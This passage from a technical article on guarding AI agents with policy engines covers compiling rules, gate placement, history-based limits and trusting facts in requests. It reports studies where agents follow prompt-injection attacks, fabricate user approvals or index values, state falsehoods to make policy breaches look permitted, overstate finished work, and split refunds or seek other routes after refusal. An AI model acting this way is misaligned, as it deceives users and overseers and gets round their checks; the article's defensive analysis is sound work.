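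The recordings could not have revealed the mistake. They contained three attempted cancellations, all of which the model had labelled as violations, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched the labels. Translating the rules back did not prevent the mistake either, perhaps because the pipeline compares each rule with its own requirement, and the fault lay in how several requirements combined. Palumbo and colleagues add that the same underlying model did both the translating and the labelling, so if it misinterpreted the policy the same way in both tasks, the rules and labels would still agree.

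### Fixing the limits before writing the rules

AutoCedar, the system by Vatsa and colleagues that drafts Cedar rules against a reviewed target, avoids depending on whatever happened to be recorded. Its target has two parts. A floor is a set of requests that the final policy must allow, and a ceiling is the largest set that it may allow. If *L* contains every request in the floors and *U* every request within the ceilings, the policy *P* has to satisfy

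*L* ⊆ sem(*P*) ⊆ *U*

where sem(*P*) is again the set of requests that *P* allows. The shop's floor might contain all refunds of up to $200 on orders from the last 90 days. Its ceiling might add larger refunds that a manager has approved. A policy that stops at $150 violates the floor, and Cedar's solver can return a refund of $180 as an example. A policy that forgets the age limit violates the ceiling. The airline's mistake would also have come to light, provided that somebody had written a floor for business-class cancellations.

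A language model breaks the document into individual conditions and proposes a short piece of Cedar code for each. A reviewer, either a person or another model, sees each condition in plain English beside its source sentence and approves or rejects it. The program then calculates the floors and ceilings from the approved conditions.

The reviewer also approves a map of how the conditions combine, because the written policy may be ambiguous. "The producer may also download any track" could give producers a new right, or it could restrict an existing right to people who are also producers. If the document does not make clear whether its list of permitted cases is complete, the system requests clarification. When the list is complete, the floor and the ceiling are the same, which leaves no choice about what the policy permits.

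Once the target is fixed, a model gets up to 20 attempts to write the policy. After each failed attempt, the program reports whether to tighten or loosen the policy and includes a counterexample if it has one. This part is comparatively easy because, as Vatsa and colleagues point out, simply joining the calculated floors together would give a policy that passes.

Using GPT-6-Luna, AutoCedar produced a policy that allowed exactly the same requests as an independently built reference policy in 178 of 200 cases. When asked for a policy directly, the same model matched the reference in 132 cases. AutoCedar failed to finish three cases, and in the other 19 it produced a policy that satisfied its own target but differed from the reference.

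All 19 errors came from the target, and the solver worked correctly in every case. In 17 of the errors, a floor included requests that the reference policy denies, so the system proved that the policy allowed requests it should have refused.

The 89% success rate is probably higher than a company should expect. A language model had written the requirements from structured specifications, so they were more explicit than real policy documents, and both methods were given a correct schema. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers.

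### The wrong vocabulary

A correct schema is a large head start. In the musician's case, where any band's members could download her album, the bad version of the condition is

`principal.role == "band member"`

and the good version is

`resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)`

The good version checks whether the user is a member of the band whose album contains the track. The bad version leaves out the album.

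If a reviewer approves the bad version of the schema, the floor, the ceiling and the policy all use it, and the solver's proof that they agree is still valid. The schema records each user's role but not their band, so it cannot distinguish the drummer from a stranger in another band, and the solver cannot find a counterexample.

The shop's policy that "a manager must approve" can fail in the same way. If the schema records only who is a manager, a warehouse manager can approve a refund for a customer in another country. The schema has to link orders to managers before a rule can require approval from the manager responsible for the order.

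In another experiment, Vatsa and colleagues took 316 access requests from requirements for a course-registration system, a conference-reviewing system and a medical-records system, and let each method write its own schema. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided 109 of those correctly.

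On the medical records, direct generation's schema could express slightly more requests than AutoCedar's, 189 against 181, because its generic resources and broad actions fit almost any request. But direct generation decided only 51 of those 189 correctly, because rules can't distinguish between different records if the schema treats them as the same kind of thing.

### Tests and proofs

Two other compilers produce program code instead of rules in a policy language. According to Yu and colleagues, one of them, by Zwerdling and colleagues, writes a guard for each tool. A language model generates example calls that obey or violate the policy, and the system turns these into tests and rewrites the guard until it passes them. The resulting guards are evaluated on a separate set of 61 hand-written tests.

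Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a proof. A language model writes a policy function in Python together with a contract. The contract has preconditions, which must hold before the function runs, and postconditions, which must hold afterwards. In the usual notation the system tries to prove

{*C*_pre} *p* {*C*_post}

meaning that if the preconditions hold when the function *p* starts, the postconditions will hold when it finishes. For the refund rule, the precondition could be that the amount is a positive number, and the postcondition that if the function returns "allow", the amount is at most 200 or a manager has approved. VeriGuard first runs generated tests and then passes the function to a program verifier called Nagini. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the language model for another try.

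Unlike the tests, the proof covers every amount. However, a function that refuses all refunds would satisfy the postcondition above, because it never returns "allow". The contract must also require small refunds to pass, as AutoCedar's floor does.

In VeriGuard, the same model writes the code and the contract the code is checked against. If the model takes "manager" to mean any manager, the code and the contract will share that interpretation, and the proof will succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that sound verification depends on a person checking that the constraints match the intent. VeriGuard can ask the user about ambiguities, but when no user is available, it picks the most plausible interpretation.

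Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one at a time and tested each version against attacks on agents. Generating a policy cut the average attack success rate from about 54% to 10%, and the rate had already fallen to zero by the time they added formal verification, so verification was probably not what stopped these attacks. It could still matter for cases that these attacks do not cover, but the experiment does not demonstrate that benefit.

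VeriGuard also uses a language model to extract the function's arguments from the agent's text while the agent is working. The model may supply an argument that the text doesn't contain. In an example from VeriGuard's instructions, the text asks for an email to alex@example.com and to "Dona Jhonson", and the example answer lists the second recipient as dona@example.com, an address that appears nowhere in the text. A verified function would then decide correctly about a guessed address. For the shop, the argument might be whether a manager approved, and the model might rely on a customer's assurance that one did.

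### What a reviewer can catch

Anyone who read the telecom sentence beside a plain description of its rule would see that the rule was backwards. Reviewers can easily find such mistakes when they compare one sentence with one condition at a time, but finding them in a finished policy of several hundred lines is much harder.

A misreading is harder to catch when people naturally make it too. Yu and colleagues also wrote 16 airline rules by hand to measure violations independently of the compiler. When they checked 228 calls that the compiled rules had refused, the hand-written rules refused all of them. Some of those refusals were still wrong, because Yu and colleagues had read "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" the same way as the compiler, and both sets of rules blocked cabin changes as well.

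Yu and colleagues found errors in the rules by giving a language model the full policy and the conversation before each refused call, then asking whether the policy permitted the call. The model identified three of the wrong refusals but repeated the rules' mistake on a fourth.

Models are unreliable reviewers in other ways. In a separate audit, Yu and colleagues compared the hand-written airline and retail rules with the judgement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 160 calls. The two agreed about half the time. The researchers reviewed 77 disagreements and found that the model got the facts wrong in 30. For instance, it judged bookings made 23 hours earlier to be too old for a 24-hour cancellation window. Another 43 were differences of interpretation, and some of those concerned an instruction to list the details of an action before asking for confirmation, which the rules did not check.

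Three of the disagreements, however, revealed gaps in the hand-written rules. One was a refund to a card that the policy did not allow, and the other two were exchanges of an item for itself. Adding rules for these cases raised the measured rate of retail violations under the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%. The reviewer found violations that the people who wrote the rules had missed, but was wrong on dozens of other calls, and people had to check the recorded facts to tell which objections were right.

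All these methods compare rules with a document, and the document may be incomplete. If the shop's handbook limits each refund but not the total for an order, a careful reviewer will approve a rule that does the same. The reviewer would have to know what the shop was trying to prevent to notice the missing limit.

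## Actions and sequences that the gate does not see

A refund that reaches the payment service by a path without a gate is not checked against the $200 limit, however well the engine works. Even a gate on every path can miss a series of refunds that are each acceptable but add up to more than the shop would allow.

### Checking every access

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named the first requirement "complete mediation" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), meaning that a system must check every access to every object. They were also skeptical of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the person's authority may have changed since. For the shop, complete mediation means that the payment service sends no refund until the engine has allowed that particular refund. How close the shop gets to this depends largely on where it puts the gate.

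The gate can sit in a network gateway between the agent and its tools, as in AgentCore. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes another gateway, from the data company Redpanda. Redpanda's gateway receives the complete request before the tool runs and the complete response before the model reads it, so it can remove a card number from an order record as well as block a call. It also holds the tool's password, which the agent never gets, so an agent that finds another route to the tool still can't log in.

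Software in the gateway has to translate each exchange into the terms that the rules use. If the translation leaves out an operation or a field, the rules do not cover it. Millstone and colleagues say the company must block that path or control it separately. They add that a tool hidden from the agent's list still needs a check if the agent can call it.

A gate can also run inside the agent's own software. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe their gate of this kind, FORGE, in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. FORGE uses Datalog rules and wraps the functions through which common agent toolkits call tools. It also wraps two widely used Python libraries for web requests, so a tool that contacts an outside service through either library triggers a check. FORGE does not cover other channels until somebody wraps them. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) describes a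 similar gate for coding agents, which checks each command that the agent declares but not what the resulting program does when it runs.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the checks in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program on the machine depends on the kernel to open files, start other programs and make network connections, so the checks also cover programs that the agent starts indirectly. But the kernel has little information about what an action means. It would detect that the agent's program connected to the payment service, but not the order number or the amount.

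| Position of the gate | What it observes | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Network gateway | Tool calls with their arguments, and in some products the responses | Actions that do not pass through the gateway |
| Agent's software | Tool calls, and in FORGE also messages and web requests | Channels that nobody has wrapped, and what a program does after it starts |
| Operating system | Programs, files and network connections | The business meaning of a request, and changes inside a remote service |

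Zheng and colleagues measured how much a gate's position matters for coding agents. They took 38 rules from real software projects and had an agent generate five recordings for each. Two recordings obeyed the rule, one broke it directly through a tool call, and two broke it indirectly through another program. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, while three gates that worked on tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. Those three did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none in one of the two indirect groups. Two thirds of the violations were indirect by design, so the experiment measures what each gate can detect but not how often working agents act indirectly.

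The shop probably needs two of these positions. Only a gate that reads the tool call can compare the amount with $200, while controls in the operating system or network can make the gateway the agent's only way out. Those controls matter more because some agents look for another route after a refusal. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a programming language with the restriction built in. Scripts in this language can access the computer only through a fixed set of operations, each of which checks a Cedar policy when called.

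A gate can be very effective when every call goes through it. Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials with simulated versions of two office systems, Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a failure when protected data reached the agent or its answer, or when a forbidden change went through. Failures fell from 57.6% of trials without the gateway to 0.2% with it. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, but many of the tasks completed without the gateway had involved a failure. The share completed both usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points. All calls in the experiment went through the gateway, but a company has to arrange that for itself.

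### When the gate breaks

A gate that covers every path can still fail if its checking service goes down. With the fail-open setting in the Kubernetes sample configuration, deployments continue without delay during an outage, but the cluster admits unchecked images, which may keep running after the service recovers. Setting `defaultAllow` to `false` blocks those images, but an outage then stops every new deployment the check covers, possibly including the one that would repair the service.

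Several published agent gates fail closed, as the AI SDK package does. Millstone and colleagues' design refuses a call if it can't establish the agent's identity, load the rules or evaluate them. If a call needs somebody's decision and none arrives in time, the call expires and counts as refused. According to AWS, AgentCore rejects requests without a session identifier if the engine contains any rule about earlier actions.

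Failing closed suits refunds, because a customer can wait an hour for $150 but the shop may never recover a wrong payment. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists fail-closed execution among the measures for irreversible actions. The choice is harder for an agent that restarts crashed servers, because refusing a restart prolongs the outage.

A gate can also let requests through while it appears to be working. Prempti has a shadow mode like the AI SDK package's, and AgentCore offers one for individual rules. If an engineer forgets to turn shadow mode off after testing, the log records refusals for requests that actually went through.

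### Five refunds of $180

Suppose a customer wants $900 back on one order. The shop's rule stops the agent from refunding $900 at once but allows five refunds of $180, because each is below $200 and plain Cedar has no record of the earlier ones. This can happen without an attacker, since an agent trying to help the customer might split the refund after the first refusal.

The limit has to apply to the sum. If *a*ᵢ is the amount of refund *i* on the order and *t*ᵢ is the time of the request, then a refund requested at time *t* should pass without a manager only if

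Σ *a*ᵢ ≤ 200, summed over all *i* with *t* − 24 hours ≤ *t*ᵢ ≤ *t*

where the sum includes the refund now requested. Dogwood, the extension of Cedar that can refer to earlier actions, can express this. The following rule adapts an example from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
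)
when temporal {
  exists (refunded: Long).
    (sum dollars for (dollars: Long), (moment: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___issue_refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.orderId: context.input.orderId,
          input.amount: dollars
        } && tp(moment)))) == refunded
    && refunded <= 200
};
```

`formerly within 24h` finds refund requests from the past 24 hours, and the `orderId` line keeps only those for the same order. `sum` adds their amounts. The variable `moment` records when each request occurred, so two requests for the same amount count separately.

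The first $180 refund passes. The second would bring the total to $360, so the rule does not permit it and default deny refuses it. The history records a refused call as an error instead of a request, so a later refund of $20 would still pass.

The shop has to delete its old permit when it adds this one. Otherwise the old permit would still allow every $180 refund, since one matching permit is enough. AWS's example avoids this by using a `forbid`, but in the shop that would also block larger refunds that a manager had approved.

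The word `request` in the rule also matters. InfoQ reports an example in which an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished when the engine checks them, while one that adds up requests refuses the third. The safer version has a small drawback for the shop. If the engine allows a refund but the payment service fails to send it, the amount still counts towards the limit, and the rule may refuse a second attempt.

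AgentCore's rules can use only a limited history. A rule can cover at most the past 24 hours, so one $180 refund a day would pass. The total also covers only one session, and the calling software chooses the session identifier. AWS therefore warns customers not to rely on such totals as a hard limit on a caller that controls its own identifier. When somebody changes a rule about history, AgentCore ends every open session, and the agent has to start again with an empty record. This resets the running total to zero, even though the earlier refunds have already been paid.

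The payment service's own records would give a better total because they cover every session and every day. If the gate received the amount already refunded on the order from those records, an ordinary Cedar rule could add the new refund and compare the sum with $200. Cedar's solver could analyse that rule, which it cannot do with the Dogwood version.

### What a monitor can enforce

Even a gate with a complete record of past actions cannot enforce some requirements. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) worked out the limit for a monitor that watches one run of a system and stops it when the next step would break the policy. The monitor's decisions can depend on everything that has happened so far, but not on what will happen next or what would have happened in other circumstances.

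Let *P* be the set of acceptable runs, let σ be a run, and let σ[..*i*] be its first *i* steps. The monitor can enforce *P* only if

σ ∉ *P* ⟹ there is an *i* such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P*

Every bad run must reach a point after which nothing could make it acceptable. Computer scientists call such a requirement a safety property.

Suppose that after every step of a bad run, some continuation would still be acceptable. If the monitor stops the run at any step, it also stops an acceptable run that began the same way. If it never stops the run, it lets the bad run through, so no monitor can handle both runs correctly.

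The rule on the running total meets Schneider's condition because once the agent has refunded $360 on an order without approval, nothing it does later can undo the violation. The monitor can stop the run just before the violation occurs.

But "every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets it" does not meet the condition, because the agent could always pay tomorrow. If the shop set a 14-day deadline, a missed refund would be visible on day 15, but refusing the agent's next call would not pay the customer. The shop would need another mechanism, such as a scheduled program that sends the refund or alerts a manager. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to add rules to Dogwood about what must eventually happen, but a gate that only allows or refuses calls could not enforce them.

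A monitor fails to enforce secrecy for a different reason. Suppose the shop does not want customers to find out whether they are on its fraud list, and the agent tells one of them that a refund will take three more days. That message reveals the secret if only customers on the list get it, but not if every customer does. To tell the difference, the monitor would have to compare this run with one in which the same customer was not on the list, and it has only the one run.

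The experiment by Millstone and colleagues produced real cases of this. Their gateway can remove a protected value from a response, but they claim only that the value is absent from that one run. In four trials, the agent's final answer contained an exact protected value that it had never received. In another trial, the number of records returned revealed information.

A monitor can instead enforce a stricter policy that it can check, such as refusing all outgoing messages after the agent has read a secret file. A violation is then visible in a single run, but the policy also blocks messages unrelated to the secret.

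### Tracing what influenced an action

FORGE enforces policies of this stricter kind. It records each message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, and draws an arrow from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. A language model's output gets an arrow from every message the model was given, including any that made no difference. When the agent proposes an action, the engine applies Datalog rules to everything that leads to it:

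```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The first rule marks an event as tainted if it is untrusted input, such as a document from outside the company. The second passes the mark to anything that depends on a tainted event, through any number of steps. Two similar rules define `HasSecret`. The last rule blocks a message from leaving the company if both untrusted input and secret data may have influenced it. When several agents work at once, the graph also separates events that could have influenced an action from those that only happened earlier.

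Palumbo and colleagues first tested FORGE on an agent that summarised a document containing hidden instructions to send out secret files. With only a prompt telling it not to leak data, the agent leaked the files in all five trials. With FORGE, it leaked them in none, and it still completed a harmless version of the task every time.

The drawback was clearer in tests of a GPT-4o-based agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. In all four configurations below, the agent also saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

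| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A language model preselects the tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, rules on where each argument came from | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |
| FORGE, no consequential action after untrusted input | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |

Both sets of FORGE rules stopped nearly all the attacks. The stricter set also stopped most of the useful work, because it allows an agent to do very little once it has read any outside text. The other set checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. Under this set, the agent completed almost twice as many ordinary tasks, but it still could not complete about a quarter of the tasks it could complete with the simple defence. The attacks that still took effect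 concerned the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this test.

FORGE had a much smaller downside in customer service, where the rules covered the order of steps and the conditions for each action. On τ²-bench, which simulates customers, Palumbo and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times with each of three models. All the agents had the company's policy in their prompts. Adding FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks.

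The airline result varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Essentially all of the average gain came from the 33 of 150 task and model combinations in which FORGE refused at least one action. The rest changed very little, as expected if the gate had nothing to refuse.

Decisions typically took less than a thousandth of a second, and the tasks took at most 7% longer. The delay was greater when agents had to repeat work. In a multi-agent system for researching drug side effects, each agent needed a supervisor's approval before consulting a US government database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. FORGE blocked all such queries, and every final answer was still correct, but the average trial took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4.

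Palumbo and colleagues guarantee FORGE's enforcement only if every relevant action goes through a wrapped function and the recorded facts are accurate. If a wrapped function starts several tasks in parallel and FORGE does not record their messages in time, the engine may make a decision using an incomplete graph. Datalog also has no built-in support for time, so an engineer who wanted a daily refund limit in FORGE would have to track timestamps, which Dogwood does automatically.

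### Labels in the operating system

ActPlane keeps a simpler history. The kernel attaches labels to programs, files and network connections, and passes them on as data moves. A program that reads a labelled password file acquires the file's label, as do any files it then writes and any programs it starts. A rule can forbid any program with that label from connecting to an outside address. As in FORGE, a label means only that the information may have reached the program or file. ActPlane does not normally remove labels, so in a long session it may refuse more and more harmless actions.

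Rules can also depend on the order of events. Zheng and colleagues found such rules in most of the software projects they surveyed. One of their examples stops an agent from recording a new version of its code unless the tests have passed since the last edit. If the rule required only that the tests had passed earlier in the session, an agent could run them once and then record untested changes for the rest of the session.

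With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9% and Linux kernel compilation by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. Zheng and colleagues took these measurements while no rule was firing, so the results exclude the time an agent spends responding to refusals.

Another test of ActPlane used 361 office and personal-assistant tasks designed to lead agents into unsafe actions. A language model wrote rules from each task's description before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent acted unsafely in 106 tasks, and ActPlane prevented this in 78 of them. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it, or about 40, so its precision was roughly two thirds.

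ActPlane does not inspect the contents of files, and a rule that names one program does not cover other software with the same effect. In the 28 unsafe tasks it missed, the harm was in a message, in the contents of a file or in a change inside another service. A wrong refund would be an example of the last, because the payment service records it in its own database, which the kernel on the agent's machine cannot reach.

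## Required fields and the facts a rule relies on

The shop can lose money if the engine receives false data, even when every refund goes through the gate and the engine evaluates every rule correctly. One rule requires a manager's approval for refunds over $200. The engine cannot confirm that approval with the manager, so it relies on the data it receives.

### Who supplies each fact

Suppose an engineer adds a field called `managerApproved` to the refund tool and writes a second permit:

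```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  context.input.amount > 200 &&
  context.input.managerApproved == true
};
```

This rule passes Cedar's validator if the tool lists the field as required. But the agent writes everything in `context.input`, so it can send a $900 refund just by setting the field to `true`. Together with the first permit, the rule allows refunds of any size, even if no manager knows about them.

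The facts in the shop's rules can come from five places, and each can go wrong in its own way.

| Supplier | Example | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Identity system | The caller is a manager | The role is out of date, or the agent is working in a manager's session |
| The shop's database | The order is 10 days old | Somebody entered the wrong date |
| The customer | The parcel arrived broken | The customer is mistaken or lying |
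| A third-party tool's description | The tool only reads data | The developer described it badly or dishonestly |
| The agent | A manager approved | The agent guessed, made it up or copied it from an attacker's text |

The same fact can come from different sources. In the 90-day rule, the agent wrote the order date, but the gate could have read it from the order database, and the rule would have looked almost the same. A reviewer therefore has to know where each field comes from as well as what the rule does with it.

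*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that classifies facts by how it obtains them. Ordinary software computes some directly from the state of the system, such as whether the agent still needs the user's approval for something. A language model reads others out of text, including where an argument came from. The gate derives the rest by combining these, so the model's mistakes carry over into the derived facts. A solver checks the policies against chosen safety properties for every possible combination of recorded facts. The resulting proof does not cover the step where the model fills in the record. If the model records that the user supplied an account number that really came from an attacker's email, the gate applies a proven policy to a false fact.

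### Looking the approval up

A better design removes `managerApproved` from the tool. The manager approves refunds on a page that the agent cannot write to, and the page stores the order number, the amount, the manager's identity and an expiry time. When the agent proposes a refund, the gate's own software searches those records and adds any approval it finds to the request. With plain Cedar, where the calling software can supply such facts, the rule becomes:

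```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context has approval &&
  context.approval.orderId == context.input.orderId &&
  context.approval.amount == context.input.amount &&
  context.approval.manager in Role::"refund-approvers" &&
  context.now < context.approval.expires
};
```

If the gate finds no approval, the `has` test is false and the refund is refused under default deny. The next two lines tie the approval to one order and one amount, so a manager's approval of $350 cannot be used to issue a $900 refund. The agent still writes the order number and the amount, but this does little harm because the payment service acts on the same two values. A false entry either fails to match the approval or requests the same refund the manager approved.

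The rule doesn't stop the agent from using one approval twice. Cedar cannot change stored data, so the gate's software has to mark the approval as used before it forwards the call. NOMOS, the compiler and gate by Yu and colleagues, likewise uses up a user's confirmation on the first attempt, so a retry after a failure needs a new one.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested a similar check on agents that operate a web browser. A web page contained planted instructions to approve access to an account that the user's task had never mentioned. The agents sent the approval in all 143 attack runs without a warning in the prompt. In 70 of those runs, the service compared each approval with the user's task and rejected all 103 requests the agents made. It also allowed the action in all 73 runs in which the task had authorised it. The comparison had to include the account because some of the bad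 approvals named the right program but the wrong account. The authorised tasks spelled out the access in full, so the result may not carry over to vaguer instructions.

### Present, well formed and true

An engine needs only the request and the rule to check that a field is present or that its value has the right form, but it needs another source of information to check that the value is true.

The Kubernetes rule on owner labels checks only that the label is present and has the required form. An engineer could write `nobody.agilebank.demo` and pass. If the gate also looked up the name in the staff directory, it would catch invented people and people who have left, but not a colleague who has never heard of the namespace.

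The Cedar rules that Mondl and colleagues generated for a medical-records agent have similar weaknesses. One allows access to patient data only if the request's purpose reads "patient care". The agent writes the purpose itself, so an agent doing research can get access by writing "patient care". The rule also doesn't apply to requests without a purpose, because some tools don't take one. Tools that do take one must therefore reject calls that omit it. The rule fired only twice in the replayed runs, perhaps because nearly every request was for patient care or because agents wrote whatever purpose would get them access.

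Another rule refuses a prescription with incomplete dosing instructions unless the request explains why they are incomplete. The software that prepares the facts for this rule checks only that the explanation is not empty, so a single word would pass.

A third rule is better because it checks the agent's entry against something the agent did not write. The agent may mark an order as urgent only if the user's messages contain words such as "stat", "hurry" or "right away". Matching words is a crude way to tell what a user wants, but the agent can't satisfy the test by itself.

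Mondl and colleagues left out many of the policy's other requirements because checking them would require judging what the agent wrote. One of these forbids the agent from adding details the user did not give, and they concluded that no rule could detect this from the arguments alone. An invented dose looks the same in the request as one the doctor stated.

### Why a field that decides access attracts false entries

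In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. This observation, now known as Goodhart's law, also applies to required fields.

Suppose a company has 100 namespaces, one per team, and owner labels are optional. Sixty teams add one because they want a call when something breaks, so a label is good evidence that somebody is responsible. Then the company requires the label for deployment. Of the other 40 teams, half enter a real owner and half type a placeholder. The share of namespaces with a label rises from 60% to 100%, while the share of labels that are true falls from nearly 100% to 80%. The rule has done some good, since 80 namespaces now have a real owner on record instead of 60. But the compliance report shows 100%, and nobody can tell from the labels which 20 are false.

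Someone who cares only about getting through the gate will enter a false value when

*c*_true > *c*_false + *pL*

where *c*_true is the cost of finding and entering the true value, *c*_false is the cost of entering a false one, *p* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is the penalty. For an owner label, *c*_false is a few seconds of typing and *p* may be close to zero. A field that determines how much scrutiny follows is worse. A team that chooses its own system's risk category can save weeks of review by choosing "low", so it gains from the false entry even when the true one costs nothing to find.

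An agent faces a similar imbalance. Finding the right ticket number may take several tool calls, and sometimes no ticket exists, but making up a plausible number takes only a few characters. An agent has no job to lose, so the penalty for a false entry matters only if somebody responds by changing the agent's training, instructions or permissions.

### Gaming and guessing

No study appears to have measured how often agents put false values into the fields a policy engine reads. Several studies have measured related behaviour, and their findings suggest quite different causes.

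Some false statements look like gaming, because they get the agent past an obstacle. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that they could not complete within the rules. One agent deleted records that it had to keep, then restored their index entries with invented values, which would satisfy a check that only tests whether an entry exists. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) studied customer-service agents running on four 2025 models on τ²-bench. They found that the agents told the customer something false that made a change look permitted, such as "booked within 24 hours", before 26% of the 227 changes that broke the policy and before none of the 667 that followed it. The agents said this in conversation, so the experiment does not show how often they would write it into a field.

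Many false values have more ordinary causes. In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025), the most common error in every model tested was using a value it had not yet obtained, which accounted for more than 66% of failures. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found made-up tool use in 0% to 42.5% of a model's wrong runs, largely because of how the surrounding software worked. The models often wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same response. The software gave priority to the answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer contained the result the model expected. One model called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its native method for calling tools.

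Faulty tools also lead to made-up answers. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested what agents do when a tool returns partial or malformed data. In 91% of these runs, the agent retried the call at most once and otherwise accepted the data as valid, and 27.8% of those runs ended with a made-up answer. When the tool refused access outright, the figure was between 11% and 15%, since an agent is unlikely to mistake a permission error for real data. If the shop's approval lookup fails, it should therefore return a clear error instead of an empty record.

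It is sometimes hard to tell gaming from guessing. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 1.8% of them, the agent severely overstated what it had achieved, sometimes by inventing human approvals. In one session, a user had asked the agent to interview them about a planned product and record their decisions for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. After each one, the agent named in its reasoning a specific choice that the user had supposedly made, and it then saved a list of these decisions. The user, who had never seen the questions, was baffled. The list was complete and in the right format, so it would have satisfied a gate that required a record of the user's decisions.

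An agent can also persuade itself that a claim it first recognised as false is true. *Trilemma* (2026) put agents in situations where honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task conflicted. Twenty agents acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false, then made it. Eighteen of them used their reasoning to dismiss the doubt before sending the claim, and 12 of those came to treat it as true.

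*System 1 agents* (2026) reports no invented values for four agents that made about 1,800 tool calls each. When a request left out something the tool required, these agents occasionally filled the gap with a value written elsewhere, between two and six times each. Such a value is real, though it belongs somewhere else, so it would be harder for a gate to reject than an invented one.

An agent that guesses a missing value may stop guessing if the form accepts "unknown", or if the refusal includes directions for finding the value. These changes do little to stop an agent that enters a false value because the true one would block its task. The gate receives the same text in both cases, so the shop should not let a large payment depend on why the agent wrote it.

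A field can be true and still mislead. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), one agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported that it was done. It had pushed to the wrong branch, so the changes never reached the request they were meant for. A `tests_passed` field would have been correct even though the job was unfinished. Overstated success made up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in that study. Other agents claim to have passed checks when they did not. In *AgentLens* (2026), at least ten of 32 reviews found problems with verification, including agents that reported a clean result despite failures or missing tools. A release rule should read the test result for the exact version about to be released from the testing system, and should also check that this version reached its intended destination.

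### Keeping the agent's claims out

Yu and colleagues apply the simplest remedy strictly. Their gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, not from anything the agent says. If an attacker's text convinces the agent that the user has approved a transfer, the agent's claim of approval doesn't change the gate's decision.

The test used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. One of the compiled rules allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the account's history. Attacks succeeded in 46.5% of runs without the gate and in none of 288 runs with it. A few rules were enough because stopping seven of the nine attacks depended on checking whether the user had named the target.

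The strictness also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, from 79.2% to 70.8%. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, but the gate refuses the payment because the account number appears only in that file. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports the same problem with a list of allowed recipients. Of 22 runs with false alarms, 15 had them because the list did not take into account that the user had authorised the recipient in ordinary prose.

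The banking rule also let some unwanted payments through. In eight of the 288 attack runs, the agent made the payment the attacker had asked for but sent it to somebody already in the account's history. The gate correctly established that the recipient was known, but no rule covered whether the user wanted the payment.

The shop would have to adapt the rule on facts, because its user is the customer. A customer's message is good evidence that the customer has confirmed an exchange, but not that a manager has approved a refund. Tool results can also be unreliable, because an agent that can add notes to an order can later read its own claim back as a tool result. The gate should read approvals only from records that the agent cannot change.

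### Signatures, lookups and audits

A signed record lets the gate verify an approval even if the agent delivers it. The approval page uses a secret key to sign the order number, amount and expiry time together, and the gate checks the signature with the matching public key. If the agent changes $350 to $900, the check fails. This works only if the agent cannot access the secret key, and the gate must still record which approvals it has already used.

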